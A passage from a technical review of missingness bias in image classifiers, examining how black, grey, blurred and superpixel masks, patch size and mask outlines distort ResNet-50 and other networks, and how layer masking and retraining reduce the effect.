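Jain and colleagues also replaced patches with a blurred copy of the same region, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels and a 21-by-21-pixel window. The weights vary little across a window this narrow, and a pixel at the midpoint of the window's edge still has 61% of the central pixel's weight. Each blurred pixel is therefore close to a plain average over a square about a tenth as wide as the image. This removes fine texture but keeps large shapes and colours.

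The ResNet-50 still showed missingness bias with blur, but less than with colours chosen independently of the image. Some of that improvement may come from content that the blur did not remove. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subject of fully blurred pictures, so the classifier may have been able to as well.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) suggests how much a blurred surround can contribute, though it tested a small vision transformer, not a ResNet-50. It searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the model's output while a heavy blur covers the rest. When grey replaced the blur, the probability of the correct class fell from 0.93 to 0.34 for a picture of a spaniel and from 1.00 to 0.26 for one of a coucal, a kind of bird. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of the coarse context that blur retains. But the search chose the pixels to work with blur, so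 part of the drop may come from switching to a fill they weren't chosen for.

Blur can also hide a classifier's reliance on a region because, as Balasubramanian and Feizi note, a model may depend heavily on part of an image and still tolerate blur or added noise there. If a classifier recognises a bus by its large red side, blurring the side will barely change the prediction, so the side will wrongly appear unimportant. Blur therefore reduces the error caused by a foreign colour but may not fully remove the region's information.

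### Patch size

Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with patches of 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels. The ResNet-50 showed the bias at every size, but less of it with very large patches.

They do not explain this, but the length of the mask's border offers a likely reason. Suppose that an image 224 pixels wide consists of $n$ by $n$ patches, and that each patch has a probability $t$ of disappearing under the mask. Two neighbouring patches have a border between them if the mask covers exactly one of the two, which has probability $2t(1-t)$. There are $2n(n-1)$ neighbouring pairs, and each pair shares a side of $224/n$ pixels. The expected border length is therefore

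$$B = 2n(n-1)\cdot\frac{224}{n}\cdot 2t(1-t) = 896\,(n-1)\,t(1-t).$$

At half masking this simplifies to $224(n-1)$.

| Patch side (pixels) | Patches in the image | Expected border at half masking (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 784 | 6,048 |
| 14 | 256 | 3,360 |
| 16 | 196 | 2,912 |
| 28 | 64 | 1,568 |
| 32 | 49 | 1,344 |
| 56 | 16 | 672 |

Patches of 56 pixels create less than a quarter as much artificial border as 16-pixel patches. They also form a four-by-four grid, which looks much less like a crossword.

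Malik and colleagues found that patches smaller than 16 pixels do more damage, as the table implies they should. With a tenth of the image set to zero, their ResNet-50 scored 75.3% with 16-pixel patches but only 44.9% with 8-pixel patches. With a fifth set to zero, the scores were 39.9% and 12.4%. The area under the whole curve was about 0.19 with 16-pixel patches and about 0.11 with 8-pixel patches.

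For the same masked area, small patches hurt classifiers more than large ones, which is good evidence that the mask itself does much of the harm. If the harm came only from lost content, small patches should hurt less. Every hidden pixel in a small patch lies close to a visible one, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so small patches should remove less information.

### Superpixels instead of squares

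A superpixel is an irregular region of similar neighbouring pixels, such as a patch of sky or the side of a dog's face. The algorithms SLIC and Quickshift divide an image into superpixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi set both to produce about 200 per image, close to the 196 square patches, to compare the three kinds of region. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy area for each kind.

| Regions | Order of removal | Black-out | Grey-out |
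|---|---|---|---|
| 16 by 16 patches | Random | 0.181 | 0.240 |
| | Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 |
| | Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 |
| SLIC | Random | 0.347 | 0.418 |
| | Most salient first | 0.200 | 0.234 |
| | Least salient first | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Quickshift | Random | 0.395 | 0.463 |
| | Most salient first | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| | Least salient first | 0.767 | 0.787 |

When masks are applied in random order, replacing black squares with black superpixels roughly doubles the area, a much larger gain than replacing them with grey squares. Class entropy also rises, from 2.574 nats for squares to 4.815 for SLIC and 4.988 for Quickshift, equivalent to going from 13 equally frequent classes to 123 and 147.

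A random selection probably removes a similar amount of useful content with all three kinds of region. Layer masking adds no fill, and its areas in random order are nearly the same for all three (0.577 for squares, 0.542 for SLIC and 0.551 for Quickshift). Most of the difference under black-out must therefore come from the look of the mask.

This difference may arise because superpixel edges tend to follow edges already in the photograph, and because irregular regions do not line up into straight, maze-like bars. Border length can't explain it, since 200 irregular regions probably have at least as much border as 196 squares.

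Masking superpixels reduces the bias but does not remove it. When Jain and colleagues blacked out 50 SLIC superpixels in images that had more than 130, the ResNet-50 was still strongly affected.

### Scattered squares and connected areas

Random black squares do more harm than black squares over the most salient patches (0.181 against 0.340), which Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute to the maze-like scatter of the random ones. The border formula gives about 2,180 pixels of border for 49 patches (a quarter of the total) scattered at random, and 448, about a fifth as much, for 49 patches in a single seven-by-seven block.

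The results for layer masking indicate that the saliency ranking does pick out important patches. With the same network and the same square patches, layer masking gives 0.577 for random removal and 0.484 when the most salient patches are removed first, as expected if salient patches carry more of the evidence. Black-out and grey-out both reverse this order, so the reversal comes from the squares painted over the patches rather than from a poor ranking.

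The reversal also disappears with superpixels, where removing the most salient regions first does more damage than random removal. This fits the explanation, but the way regions are scored and counted weakens the evidence. Balasubramanian and Feizi score a region by summing the saliency of its pixels, which favours large regions, and they measure masking by the number of regions removed. Removing the most salient superpixels first may therefore cover more of the image at each step than random removal does. Square patches avoid this problem because they all have the same area.

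Results from different papers can be hard to compare because masks with the same stated percentage may cover different areas. Malik and colleagues report that their ResNet-50 was 84.9% accurate after "20%" salient removal, against 39.9% after they removed a random 20% of the patches. Following Naseer and colleagues, they define salient removal by the share of foreground information that the removed patches contain, not by area. Half of the foreground information may sit in a tenth of the pixels, so the salient mask may be far smaller than the random one, and the difference in accuracy may not be due to arrangement alone.

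The mask colour may hardly matter when the arrangement is very simple. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) tested 35 models on objects placed against plain black, plain white or 1/f noise, a random pattern with the mix of coarse and fine variation typical of photographs. Accuracy varied little among the three, which suggests that large areas of black are not harmful in themselves. Because the fill surrounded the objects without covering any part of them, the results are little evidence about masks that do cover parts of an object.

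### Outlines that reveal the hidden object

A mask that follows the outline of an object can help the classifier to identify what it hides. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe the leak with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image. Then

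$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is the total information about the class in the masked image. On the right, the first term is the information from the visible pixels once the mask is known, the second is the information from the mask alone, and the last is the information the mask would add to the masked image. If every hidden pixel has the same fixed colour, one can identify the mask from the image, so the last term is zero and the total includes all the information the mask carries about the class.

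Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. Even if the mask covers the whole object, its position reveals the answer.

The same paper also measured the leak on CIFAR-10, using masks that explanation methods had produced by marking the most important pixels. When trained on these masks alone, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. When the fill was fixed, a second small network could tell filled pixels from original ones with almost no mistakes.

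To make the mask harder to detect, Rong and colleagues fill each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one), plus a little noise. Where neighbours are hidden too, they solve for all the missing values together. Unlike blur, this method uses only visible pixels, so it can't leak the hidden ones directly. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a separate test based on this method because ordinary masks can leak information through their shape. A more elaborate option is to fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, but Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the most plausible completion may be another snout.

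The ResNet-18 result shows how much a network can learn when trained only on masks, but it does not show that an ordinary classifier, trained on complete photographs, uses a mask's outline. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi took pictures that the ResNet-50 classified correctly and covered the objects with segmentation masks from Pixel ImageNet. They then made "broken" masks by swapping the four 112-by-112-pixel quarters of each mask between opposite corners.

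Because the swap also brings a central object back into view, only a comparison between masking methods can isolate the effect of shape. Suppose, as a simplification, that the effects add up. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy before masking, $a$ the loss from hidden content, $b$ the loss from the mask's colour, and $c$ the gain from a recognisable outline. If the broken mask has no useful outline and hides content worth $a'$, then

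$$A_{\text{object}} = A_0 - a - b + c, \qquad A_{\text{broken}} = A_0 - a' - b,$$

$$A_{\text{broken}} - A_{\text{object}} = (a - a') - c.$$

The bracket depends only on the mask's position, so it is the same for every masking method. If the difference were 15 percentage points for black-out and 45 for layer masking, the outline would add 30 points more under black-out. A small difference therefore indicates that the outline helps a lot.

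Averaged over all classes, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with the intact mask and the highest with the broken one. Black-out and grey-out thus had smaller differences in accuracy between the two masks, as expected if the ResNet-50 was using the mask outlines. For some classes, such as T-shirt, the network even did better with the intact mask, which fully covered the object, than with the broken one.

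The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Balasubramanian and Feizi assume that colour does equal harm in the middle and in the corners because the masked area is the same. But one black shape in the middle may disrupt classification more, or less, than four pieces in the corners. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so the effects will not add up exactly when most objects are visible again.

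### Misjudging the role of context

Covering the object is a common way to test whether a classifier relies on the surroundings. If the mask's outline gives information about the object, a correct answer doesn't support the usual conclusion that the background was enough, because the classifier may have used the outline.

A mask can reveal the object it covers, most clearly with sunglasses, whose black cut-out still looks like a pair of sunglasses. Obelisks have a distinctive outline and are usually grey, so grey-out has a similar effect on them. For both classes, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that accuracy fell much less under black-out or grey-out than under layer masking. A researcher who saw only the black-out result would overestimate how much the network relies on the face around the sunglasses.

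The mask colour can also push the prediction toward the wrong class. The ResNet-50 often labelled a blacked-out prairie grouse as a black grouse, a related bird which is black. It labelled colourful bee eaters as kites or vultures. In these cases accuracy fell more than under layer masking, so a researcher would *underestimate* what the network can infer from the surroundings.

The grouse example shows that a single mask can cause both errors. The mask's outline may help the network recognise a bird, while its colour suggests the wrong species. Researchers may therefore overestimate the role of the background if they count any bird as correct, or underestimate it if they require the exact species.

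Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in an average. Suppose the background alone would let a classifier recognise 30% of the images in each of two classes. If black-out gives 55% for sunglasses and 5% for prairie grouse, the average is the correct 30%, although each result is wrong by 25 percentage points. Balasubramanian and Feizi picked these classes because their results stood out, so the errors for a typical class are probably smaller.

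Repeating the test with several colours would expose the grouse problem, because a white or grey bird shape should not look like a black grouse. But the outline stays the same in any colour, so the test would still miss some cases where the outline reveals the class. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, in *Hard ImageNet* (2022), therefore changed the shape as well. Their dataset has 15 ImageNet classes with especially informative surroundings, including sunglasses, skis and hockey pucks. They covered each object with a grey mask cut to its outline, a grey rectangle, or a rectangle of neighbouring background. An off-the-shelf vision transformer still chose the original class for more than half of the pictures in each case. Since the two rectangles hide the outline, most of these predictions probably depend on the surroundings.

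A rectangular mask can hide context that the test is meant to leave visible. A box around a pair of sunglasses, for example, also hides the nose and perhaps the ears. The classifier may also associate a plain rectangle with a particular class, such as "crate".

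## How a masked region disturbs the layers of a convolutional network

Masking scattered squares disturbs a ResNet-50 more than masking one connected area, and small squares disturb it more than large ones, which suggests that the borders of the mask are responsible. The network's structure may explain how borders could have this effect. ResNet-50 starts with a layer of 7 by 7 filters and a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each small window. Sixteen residual blocks follow, each passing its input through three convolutional layers and adding the result to that input. Finally, the network averages each feature over all positions and computes the logits from these averages.

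### False edges in the first layer

A filter in the first layer can lie entirely on visible pixels, entirely on hidden ones, or across the border between them. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Hide-and-Seek*, write out the result for each case. (Their method hides random patches during training and has nothing to do with the similarly named one by Tokas and colleagues.) If $w_i$ is the filter's weight at pixel $i$, $x_i$ the value of that pixel and $v$ the replacement value, the three outputs are

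$$\sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i v, \qquad \sum_{i\ \text{visible}} w_i x_i + \sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} w_i v.$$

Singh and colleagues recommend the average colour of the training images for $v$, because all three outputs then have roughly the same expected value.

Outputs with the same average can still differ a great deal. A simple edge filter, for example, has weights of −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. In a smooth part of a photograph, the two sides nearly cancel. If the left column lies on visible pixels of value $x$ and the right column on a mask of value $c$, the output is $3(c-x)$. Its average square is nine times the average squared difference between pixel and mask, or 9 for grey and about 45 for black. Outputs at a grey border are therefore typically about 3 in size, and they average zero only because positive and negative values cancel. The network's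 next non-linear step, ReLU, stops this cancelling by setting negative values to zero. If the pixel values follow a bell curve, the average after ReLU is about 1.2 at the grey border, compared with nearly 0 in a smooth part of the scene.

Giving each masked pixel a random colour does not avoid the problem. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* recommends random colours to reduce the risk of adding new features to the image. With independent random pixels, however, the same filter produces outputs of typical size 3.1 throughout the masked region, not only at its border. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that random pixels cause about as much bias as black.

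Singh and colleagues expect the sharp transitions to do little harm, since first-layer filters are much smaller than the hidden patches and so seldom cross a border. They also saw no artefacts in the filters of a network trained with their method. If half of the 56-pixel patches in their example are hidden at random, about 11% of the positions of a 7 by 7 filter cover both hidden and visible pixels. With 16-pixel patches the share is 36%, and only 32% of the positions lie entirely on visible pixels. The first 3 by 3 filter after the pooling layer already draws on a window 19 pixels wide, wider than a patch, so away from the edges of the image at most one in sixteen of its outputs depends on visible pixels alone. A network trained on images with hidden patches can learn to ignore the false edges, but an ordinary classifier is not trained on such images.

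### From a flat square to the final average

The interior of a grey square starts at zero, and a filter without a constant term leaves it there. The next step, batch normalisation, does not. It rescales each output $z$ with a mean $\mu_z$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_z$ recorded during training, and with two learned numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{z-\mu_z}{\sigma_z} + \beta.$$

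For example, with $\mu_z=-0.3$, $\sigma_z=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, an input of zero becomes 0.7. ReLU leaves this positive value unchanged, so the next layer receives a flat square of 0.7 where the image was masked. Balasubramanian and Feizi show an example with a photograph of a dog, in which a greyed-out square has non-zero values after a few layers.

Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, fed an image of all zeros to a network that detects traffic lights. Convolutional networks usually surround each feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter) with a ring of zeros, called padding, so that filters can also work at the edge. The first layer's average output was the same everywhere because the padding matched the image. But constant terms made the map non-zero, so the padding around it created a false edge in the second layer. This artefact grew thicker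 with each layer, and by the eighth it was spreading inwards. In the affected band, the detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7%.

A false edge can therefore spread well beyond where it arises. Alsallakh and colleagues largely removed the lines by filling the ring with a mirror image of the neighbouring values. After retraining with this padding, the detector's average precision rose from 49.6% to 57.0% by a common criterion. The comparison with masks is limited because the network's weights had adapted to the ring of zeros, which was present for every training image, whereas the network has not been trained on photographs with a black square in the middle.

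At the end of ResNet-50, the feature maps have 7 by 7 positions. If $a(u)$ is the list of features at position $u$, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and the constant for class $k$, the logit is

$$z_k = b_k + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{u} w_k \cdot a(u).$$

Each of the 49 positions in the final feature map contributes to every logit, whether it covers the object or the mask. A position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, or four patches, so when half of the patches are hidden at random, only about 3 of the 49 squares contain no hidden patch. If false edges and flat areas produce features that slightly favour "crossword puzzle", nearly all positions can add to that logit, and averaging does not cancel these small contributions.

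### Layer masking step by step

Balasubramanian and Feizi designed layer masking to keep the hidden region out of this computation without changing the network's weights. It also tests the account above, because removing the false edges and non-zero interior should restore many of the lost predictions if they cause much of the bias. Alongside the image, the method carries a mask $m$, a grid with 1 at visible positions and 0 at hidden ones. At a convolutional or pooling layer with a $k$ by $k$ window, it works as follows.

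1. Multiply the layer's input by $m$, which sets all hidden positions to zero.
2. Fill a border of width $k$ inside the hidden region. In each of $k$ rounds, every hidden position that touches a visible or already filled one receives the average of those neighbours. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this neighbour padding.
3. Apply the layer with its original weights.
4. Pass $m$ through max-pooling with the same window and step size. An output counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible.

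Steps that treat each position separately, such as ReLU and batch normalisation, need no border. They can change the zeros at hidden positions, but the next layer sets these values back to zero. Where a residual block adds two branches, a position stays visible only if it is visible in both.

The final average needs a correction, since the zeros at hidden positions would pull it down. Layer masking divides by the visible share:

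$$h_m = \frac{\sum_u m(u)\,a(u)}{\sum_u m(u)}.$$

If a feature has the values 2 and 4 at two visible positions, and two other positions are hidden, the ordinary average is 1.5 and the corrected one is 3.

A small grid illustrates neighbour padding. Columns 1 and 2 are visible and get brighter from left to right and top to bottom, while columns 3 and 4 are hidden. The first round of padding fills column 3, and the second fills column 4.

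| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 (filled) | Column 4 (filled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Middle row | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom row | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |

The top cell of column 3 touches the visible values 4 and 6, so it becomes 5. The cell below touches 4, 6 and 8 and becomes 6. The next table gives the outputs of the earlier edge filter, centred on the middle row. For comparison, the second column shows what the outputs would be if the hidden part of the scene continued to brighten at the same rate.

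| Centre of the filter | Scene continues | Neighbour padding | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 2 | 12 | 6 | −12 |
| Column 3 | 12 | 0 | −18 |

Zeros reverse the sign of the output and, in column 3, also increase its magnitude, so a filter for the opposite kind of edge now responds strongly. Neighbour padding doesn't create this false edge, but it weakens the real gradient because an average of neighbouring values doesn't continue their trend.

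### The ablation on ResNet-50

When Balasubramanian and Feizi removed a random half of the 16 by 16 patches, a ResNet-50 kept its accuracy above 70% with layer masking, but fell to almost zero with ordinary masking. To find out which parts of the method matter, they also tested a version that leaves zeros at the border instead of neighbour averages, and one that applies masking only in the first two residual blocks. The table gives areas under the masking curve, averaged over several ways of dividing the image and several orders of removal.

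| Method | Accuracy | Class entropy (nats) | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-out | 0.388 | 4.647 | 0.409 |
| Grey-out | 0.440 | 4.941 | 0.464 |
| Layer masking, zeros at the border | 0.450 | 5.039 | 0.475 |
| Layer masking, first two residual blocks only | 0.510 | 5.096 | 0.539 |
| Layer masking, all layers | 0.560 | 5.602 | 0.591 |

The two versions that mask all layers differ only in what fills the border, and this difference raises the accuracy area from 0.450 to 0.560, almost two thirds of the total improvement over black-out. Since both versions hide the same pixels and use the same network weights, this is good evidence that artefacts at the border cause much of the effect.

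Layer masking with zeros at the border does hardly better than grey-out, although it keeps the interior at zero throughout and corrects the final average. This ablation can't show how much harm a non-zero interior does, because the zeros also create a sharp edge at every layer, while grey-out creates one only in the input image. The harm from the repeated edges may offset the benefit of an empty interior. Balasubramanian and Feizi's pictures of the features after the first residual block show a bright line along the top of the hidden square for both grey-out and zeros. They hypothesize that the line comes from edge-sensitive filters, but the pictures show only one set of features for one dog.

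Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested a version of layer masking limited to the early blocks of ResNet-50. They describe it as masking half of the layers, which probably means the first two of the four groups that make up the network's 16 residual blocks. This version achieves 58% of the accuracy gain that full layer masking has over grey-out, and they conclude that masking further layers brings diminishing returns. For class entropy, however, it achieves only 23% of the gain. Masking the early blocks restores many correct answers, but the remaining errors still fall in relatively few classes unless the later layers ignore the hidden region too.

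The ablation's exact figures need some caution. Averaging the nine settings in the paper's main results gives 0.399 for black-out, 0.442 for grey-out and 0.541 for full layer masking, so the ablation seems to use a somewhat different set of tests. The methods rank in the same order, but layer masking's advantage over grey-out is 0.10 in the main results, compared with 0.12 in the ablation. Grey-out does better than layer masking on some networks trained on images with grey patches.

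### Partial convolution and stronger edges

An older method treats the border in a different way. Partial convolution, which Liu, Reda and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions*, computes the filter's output from the visible inputs alone and scales it up to make up for the missing ones. For a window with inputs $X$, mask $M$, weights $W$ and constant $b$, the output is

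$$W^{T}(X \odot M)\,\frac{\mathrm{sum}(\mathbf{1})}{\mathrm{sum}(M)} + b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position and the fraction is the total number of inputs divided by the number of visible ones. If nothing in the window is visible, the output is zero.

This correction is right for a filter that takes averages. In the small grid, a 3 by 3 window centred on the middle of column 3 has three visible inputs, 4, 6 and 8. With zeros in the other six places, the window's average is 2, and scaling by 9/3 restores the correct 6. For the edge filter, the same factor turns the false output of −18 into −54.

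If false edges do the damage, partial convolution should therefore perform badly in a network that never trained with it. It does. For random 16 by 16 patches, Balasubramanian and Feizi report these areas:

| Method | Accuracy | Class entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Black-out | 0.181 | 2.574 |
| Partial convolution | 0.192 | 3.859 |
| Grey-out | 0.240 | 3.289 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 5.651 |

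Partial convolution never processes a black or grey pixel, yet it is barely more accurate than black-out. The entropy column shows that it spreads its predictions over more classes than grey-out does (the equivalent of 47 against 27), but it gets fewer of them right. Stronger edge responses evidently reduce accuracy without concentrating the errors in the same few classes to the same degree. The concentration on mazes and crosswords must depend on something besides the strength of the false edges, perhaps the flat dark areas between them.

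Partial convolution fails here because the network's weights were trained without it. Liu and colleagues train their network with partial convolution, and Alsallakh and colleagues found that it works well as padding when the network is trained with it from the start.

### What neighbour padding adds to the picture

Layer masking removes an artefact, but it also supplies plausible colours for the masked region, much like the fill that Rong and colleagues use. The first layer of ResNet-50 has a 7-pixel window, so neighbour padding fills a border seven pixels wide. In a single 16 by 16 patch with visible surroundings, this leaves only the central 2 by 2 pixels empty. The padding reveals no hidden pixels, but the first layer in effect receives a picture in which the surroundings continue smoothly into the holes.

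The mask also shrinks from layer to layer. After the first layer, such a patch would span 8 by 8 positions, but only 5 by 5 of them would still count as hidden, because the others each have at least one visible input. After the pooling layer, only 1 of the patch's 4 by 4 positions would count as hidden. From there on, most of the patch counts as visible, even though the network computed its features partly from the fill.

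Some of the gain may therefore come from filling the holes well rather than from keeping them out of later layers. A direct test would be to fill the holes once by neighbour padding and then run the unmodified network. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe a similar version that masks only the first convolution and the steps directly after it, but they don't include it in their table of results.

Methods that train networks to reconstruct hidden patches face the same difficulty. *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks* (2023) notes that zeroed patches shift the distribution of pixel values and that the mask's pattern vanishes after several convolutions. It uses sparse convolution, which computes outputs only at visible positions, so the mask keeps its shape in every layer. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) instead fills the patches with the mean colour, which distorts local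 statistics less, and marks the hidden positions in a later feature map. *Structure-Guided Mixed Masked Pretraining and Spatial Continuity Regularization for Printed Circuit Board* (2026) resizes the mask for each stage of the network and suppresses the features at hidden positions. All three methods train the network on masked images, so they offer little evidence about a classifier that was not trained on them.

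Sridhar and colleagues argue that the bias is a superficial artefact of the output rather than a problem deep in the network, because a linear correction of the logits removes much of it. But their image experiments used a vision transformer, and they did not test layer masking. A successful correction at the output also does not show where the bias originates. ResNet-50's logits are a linear function of its averaged features, so a false edge in the first layer could well end up as a regular shift in the logits.

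### From single filters to "crossword puzzle"

The closest evidence on how single filters respond to a masked region concerns padding, the ring of zeros around feature maps. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) compared each filter's outputs along the four edges of its map with those in the centre. To exclude ordinary edge detectors, they repeated the comparison using only the most extreme outputs from the centre. In a ResNet-50, 81 filters responded distinctively to the ring, or 2.0% of those measuring 3 by 3 or more. The share was 2.7% in a MobileNet and 1.7% in a GoogLeNet. A slightly looser threshold raises the ResNet-50 count to 193.

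In Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues' examples, the distinctive response disappears when reflected content replaces the zeros. One of these filters responds a row away from the border, where its window can't reach the ring of zeros, so an earlier layer must have passed the information on. Layer masking with zeros at the border puts the same kind of zeros into the middle of every map. These filters may then respond to a masked region as if the picture ended there, which would help explain that version's poor result, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not test masks.

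Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images*, built filters from a mathematical model of how the visual cortex completes interrupted borders. The filters improved accuracy on images covered by stripes or grids, which fits the idea that how a network treats borders matters. However, the images were small pictures of digits, letters and clothes, which are much simpler than ImageNet photographs.

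None of this work shows how a false edge leads to a particular wrong label, though a suitable method exists. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, by their importance for each class. Removing the 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to near chance, while removing the other 492 left it high. Researchers could use the same procedure to find the units behind "crossword puzzle", switch them off and count how many masked photographs still receive that label, but no published study appears to have done so.

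## Differences between architectures and training recipes

The bias might come from convolution, because a convolutional filter creates a false edge wherever it crosses the border of a mask. It might also come from training, because an ordinary ResNet-50 is trained on many images of crossword puzzles but none of flatworms masked with black squares. Researchers can compare the two explanations by testing different networks with the same masks and by training one network in different ways.

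### Seven convolutional designs

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested seven convolutional designs on images with random 16 by 16 patches masked. AlexNet, from 2012, is the oldest, and SqueezeNet is a very small network. In DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. WideResNet-50 is a ResNet-50 with more filters per layer. EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 are designed for high accuracy with little computation, and both were trained with augmentations that put grey areas into the images. A second ResNet-50, listed below as "augmented", was also trained with such augmentations. The values are areas under the masking curve.

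| Network | Grey areas in training | Accuracy, black | Accuracy, grey | Unchanged, black | Unchanged, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | no | 0.115 | 0.181 | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| SqueezeNet | no | 0.117 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.182 |
| DenseNet | no | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.184 | 0.272 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.253 |
| WideResNet-50 | no | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.226 | 0.293 |
| EfficientNet | yes | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.261 | 0.686 |
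| MobileNet-v3 | yes | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.278 | 0.633 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | yes | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.671 | 0.746 |

The accuracy columns put AlexNet and SqueezeNet at a disadvantage because these networks also make more mistakes on clean images. The unchanged-prediction rate avoids this problem because it starts at 1 for every network. The five networks trained without grey areas are slightly closer together on this measure than on accuracy, ranging from 0.128 to 0.226 under black-out and from 0.182 to 0.293 under grey-out. The new training recipe raises ResNet-50's rate under grey-out from 0.253 to 0.746, a gain more than four times as large as the spread among those five networks.

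The skew toward a few classes also depends more on training than on architecture. Under grey-out, the class entropy of the five plain networks is equivalent to 19 to 36 equally frequent classes, compared with about 351 for the augmented ResNet-50. AlexNet has the most even spread of the five, so newer classifiers are not necessarily less skewed.

Some networks may need to see more of a picture than others, so layer masking, which keeps the fill out of the computation, serves as a baseline for each network. The five plain networks keep only 26% to 37% as many predictions under black-out as under layer masking. EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 both keep 45% as many, and the augmented ResNet-50 keeps 8% more under black-out.

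### Tolerance for grey and for black

EfficientNet keeps 69% of its predictions on average when the patches are grey, but only 26% when they are black. MobileNet-v3 shows nearly the same contrast. In the plain networks, the results for the two colours never differ by more than 9 percentage points. Training with grey areas therefore seems to have made EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 more robust to grey patches, but not to masks in general.

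The augmented ResNet-50 does not fit this pattern, since it also performs well with black patches. Its recipe, a complete training procedure that Wightman, Touvron and Jégou published in 2021, may differ from the plain one in more than the grey areas, and another difference may have made the network tolerant of black patches. The change from 0.253 to 0.746 is good evidence that training can remove most of the bias from a convolutional network, but it does not show which part of the training did so.

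In all five plain networks and under both colours, random removal does more damage than removing the most salient patches first, the same reversal seen in the plain ResNet-50. The next table gives accuracy areas for the networks trained on images with grey areas, with the plain ResNet-50 for comparison.

| Network | Black, random | Black, most salient first | Grey, random | Grey, most salient first |
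|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| EfficientNet | 0.252 | 0.424 | 0.661 | 0.580 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.621 | 0.562 |
| ResNet-50, augmented | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.723 | 0.624 |

EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3 show the reversal with black patches but not with grey ones. The weights and the hidden patches are the same in both cases, so the reversal can't be a fixed property of these designs. It disappears when the fill colour is one that appeared in training. The augmented ResNet-50 doesn't show it with either colour.

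Under layer masking, the accuracy area is 0.577 for the plain ResNet-50 and 0.605 for the augmented one. The training recipe seems to have improved the network's handling of the mask far more than its use of the remaining patches. This comparison may underrate the augmented network, though, because neither network was trained with layer masking.

The tolerance also depends on the shape of the masked regions. When the masked regions are black, the augmented ResNet-50 has an accuracy area of 0.498 for random SLIC superpixels and 0.651 for squares. Lost content explains little of this gap, since layer masking gives the same network 0.585 for superpixels and 0.605 for squares. In the plain network, black superpixels do less harm than black squares. Random erasing, one of the common augmentations that Balasubramanian and Feizi mention, blanks out rectangles. If the training recipe included something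 similar, the augmented network may have become used to straight-edged holes in particular.

Augmentation does not stop a network from using the outline of a mask. Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated their test with object-shaped and broken masks on the augmented ResNet-50. Its average accuracy was now at least as high under black-out and grey-out as under layer masking. But for sunglasses and megaliths (large standing stones), accuracy fell less under black-out and grey-out than under layer masking, which suggests that the network was still using the outline. By contrast, crates and pizzas fill most of the picture, so their outline reveals little, and grey-out worked best once the broken mask brought parts of the object back into view.

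More training may not solve this, because the shape of a masked region can reveal the class. A network can learn to ignore black patches in random places, since they are unrelated to the class. But a hole in the shape of sunglasses is evidence for sunglasses, so a network trained on such images would probably learn to use it.

### Retraining on half-hidden images

In a more controlled comparison, Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on images with a random half of the patches blacked out, and a ViT-S on images with half of the tokens dropped. They kept everything else the same as in the ordinary versions of the two networks, including the ResNet-50's 90 passes through the training images, which took about 20 hours on four GPUs.

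Jain and colleagues then removed patches from test images and recorded how often each network kept its prediction. The retrained ResNet-50 kept far more of its predictions than the original, but the retrained ViT-S behaved almost exactly like the original. They conclude that researchers should retrain convolutional networks before testing them on masked images, but need not retrain vision transformers if they drop the tokens for the removed patches.

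This is the best-controlled evidence that training matters for the ResNet-50, because both versions had the same filters, learning schedule and other augmentations. It also shows that a convolutional network can be trained to handle false edges. However, the experiment used black in both training and testing, and the EfficientNet results suggest that the benefit may not carry over to another colour.

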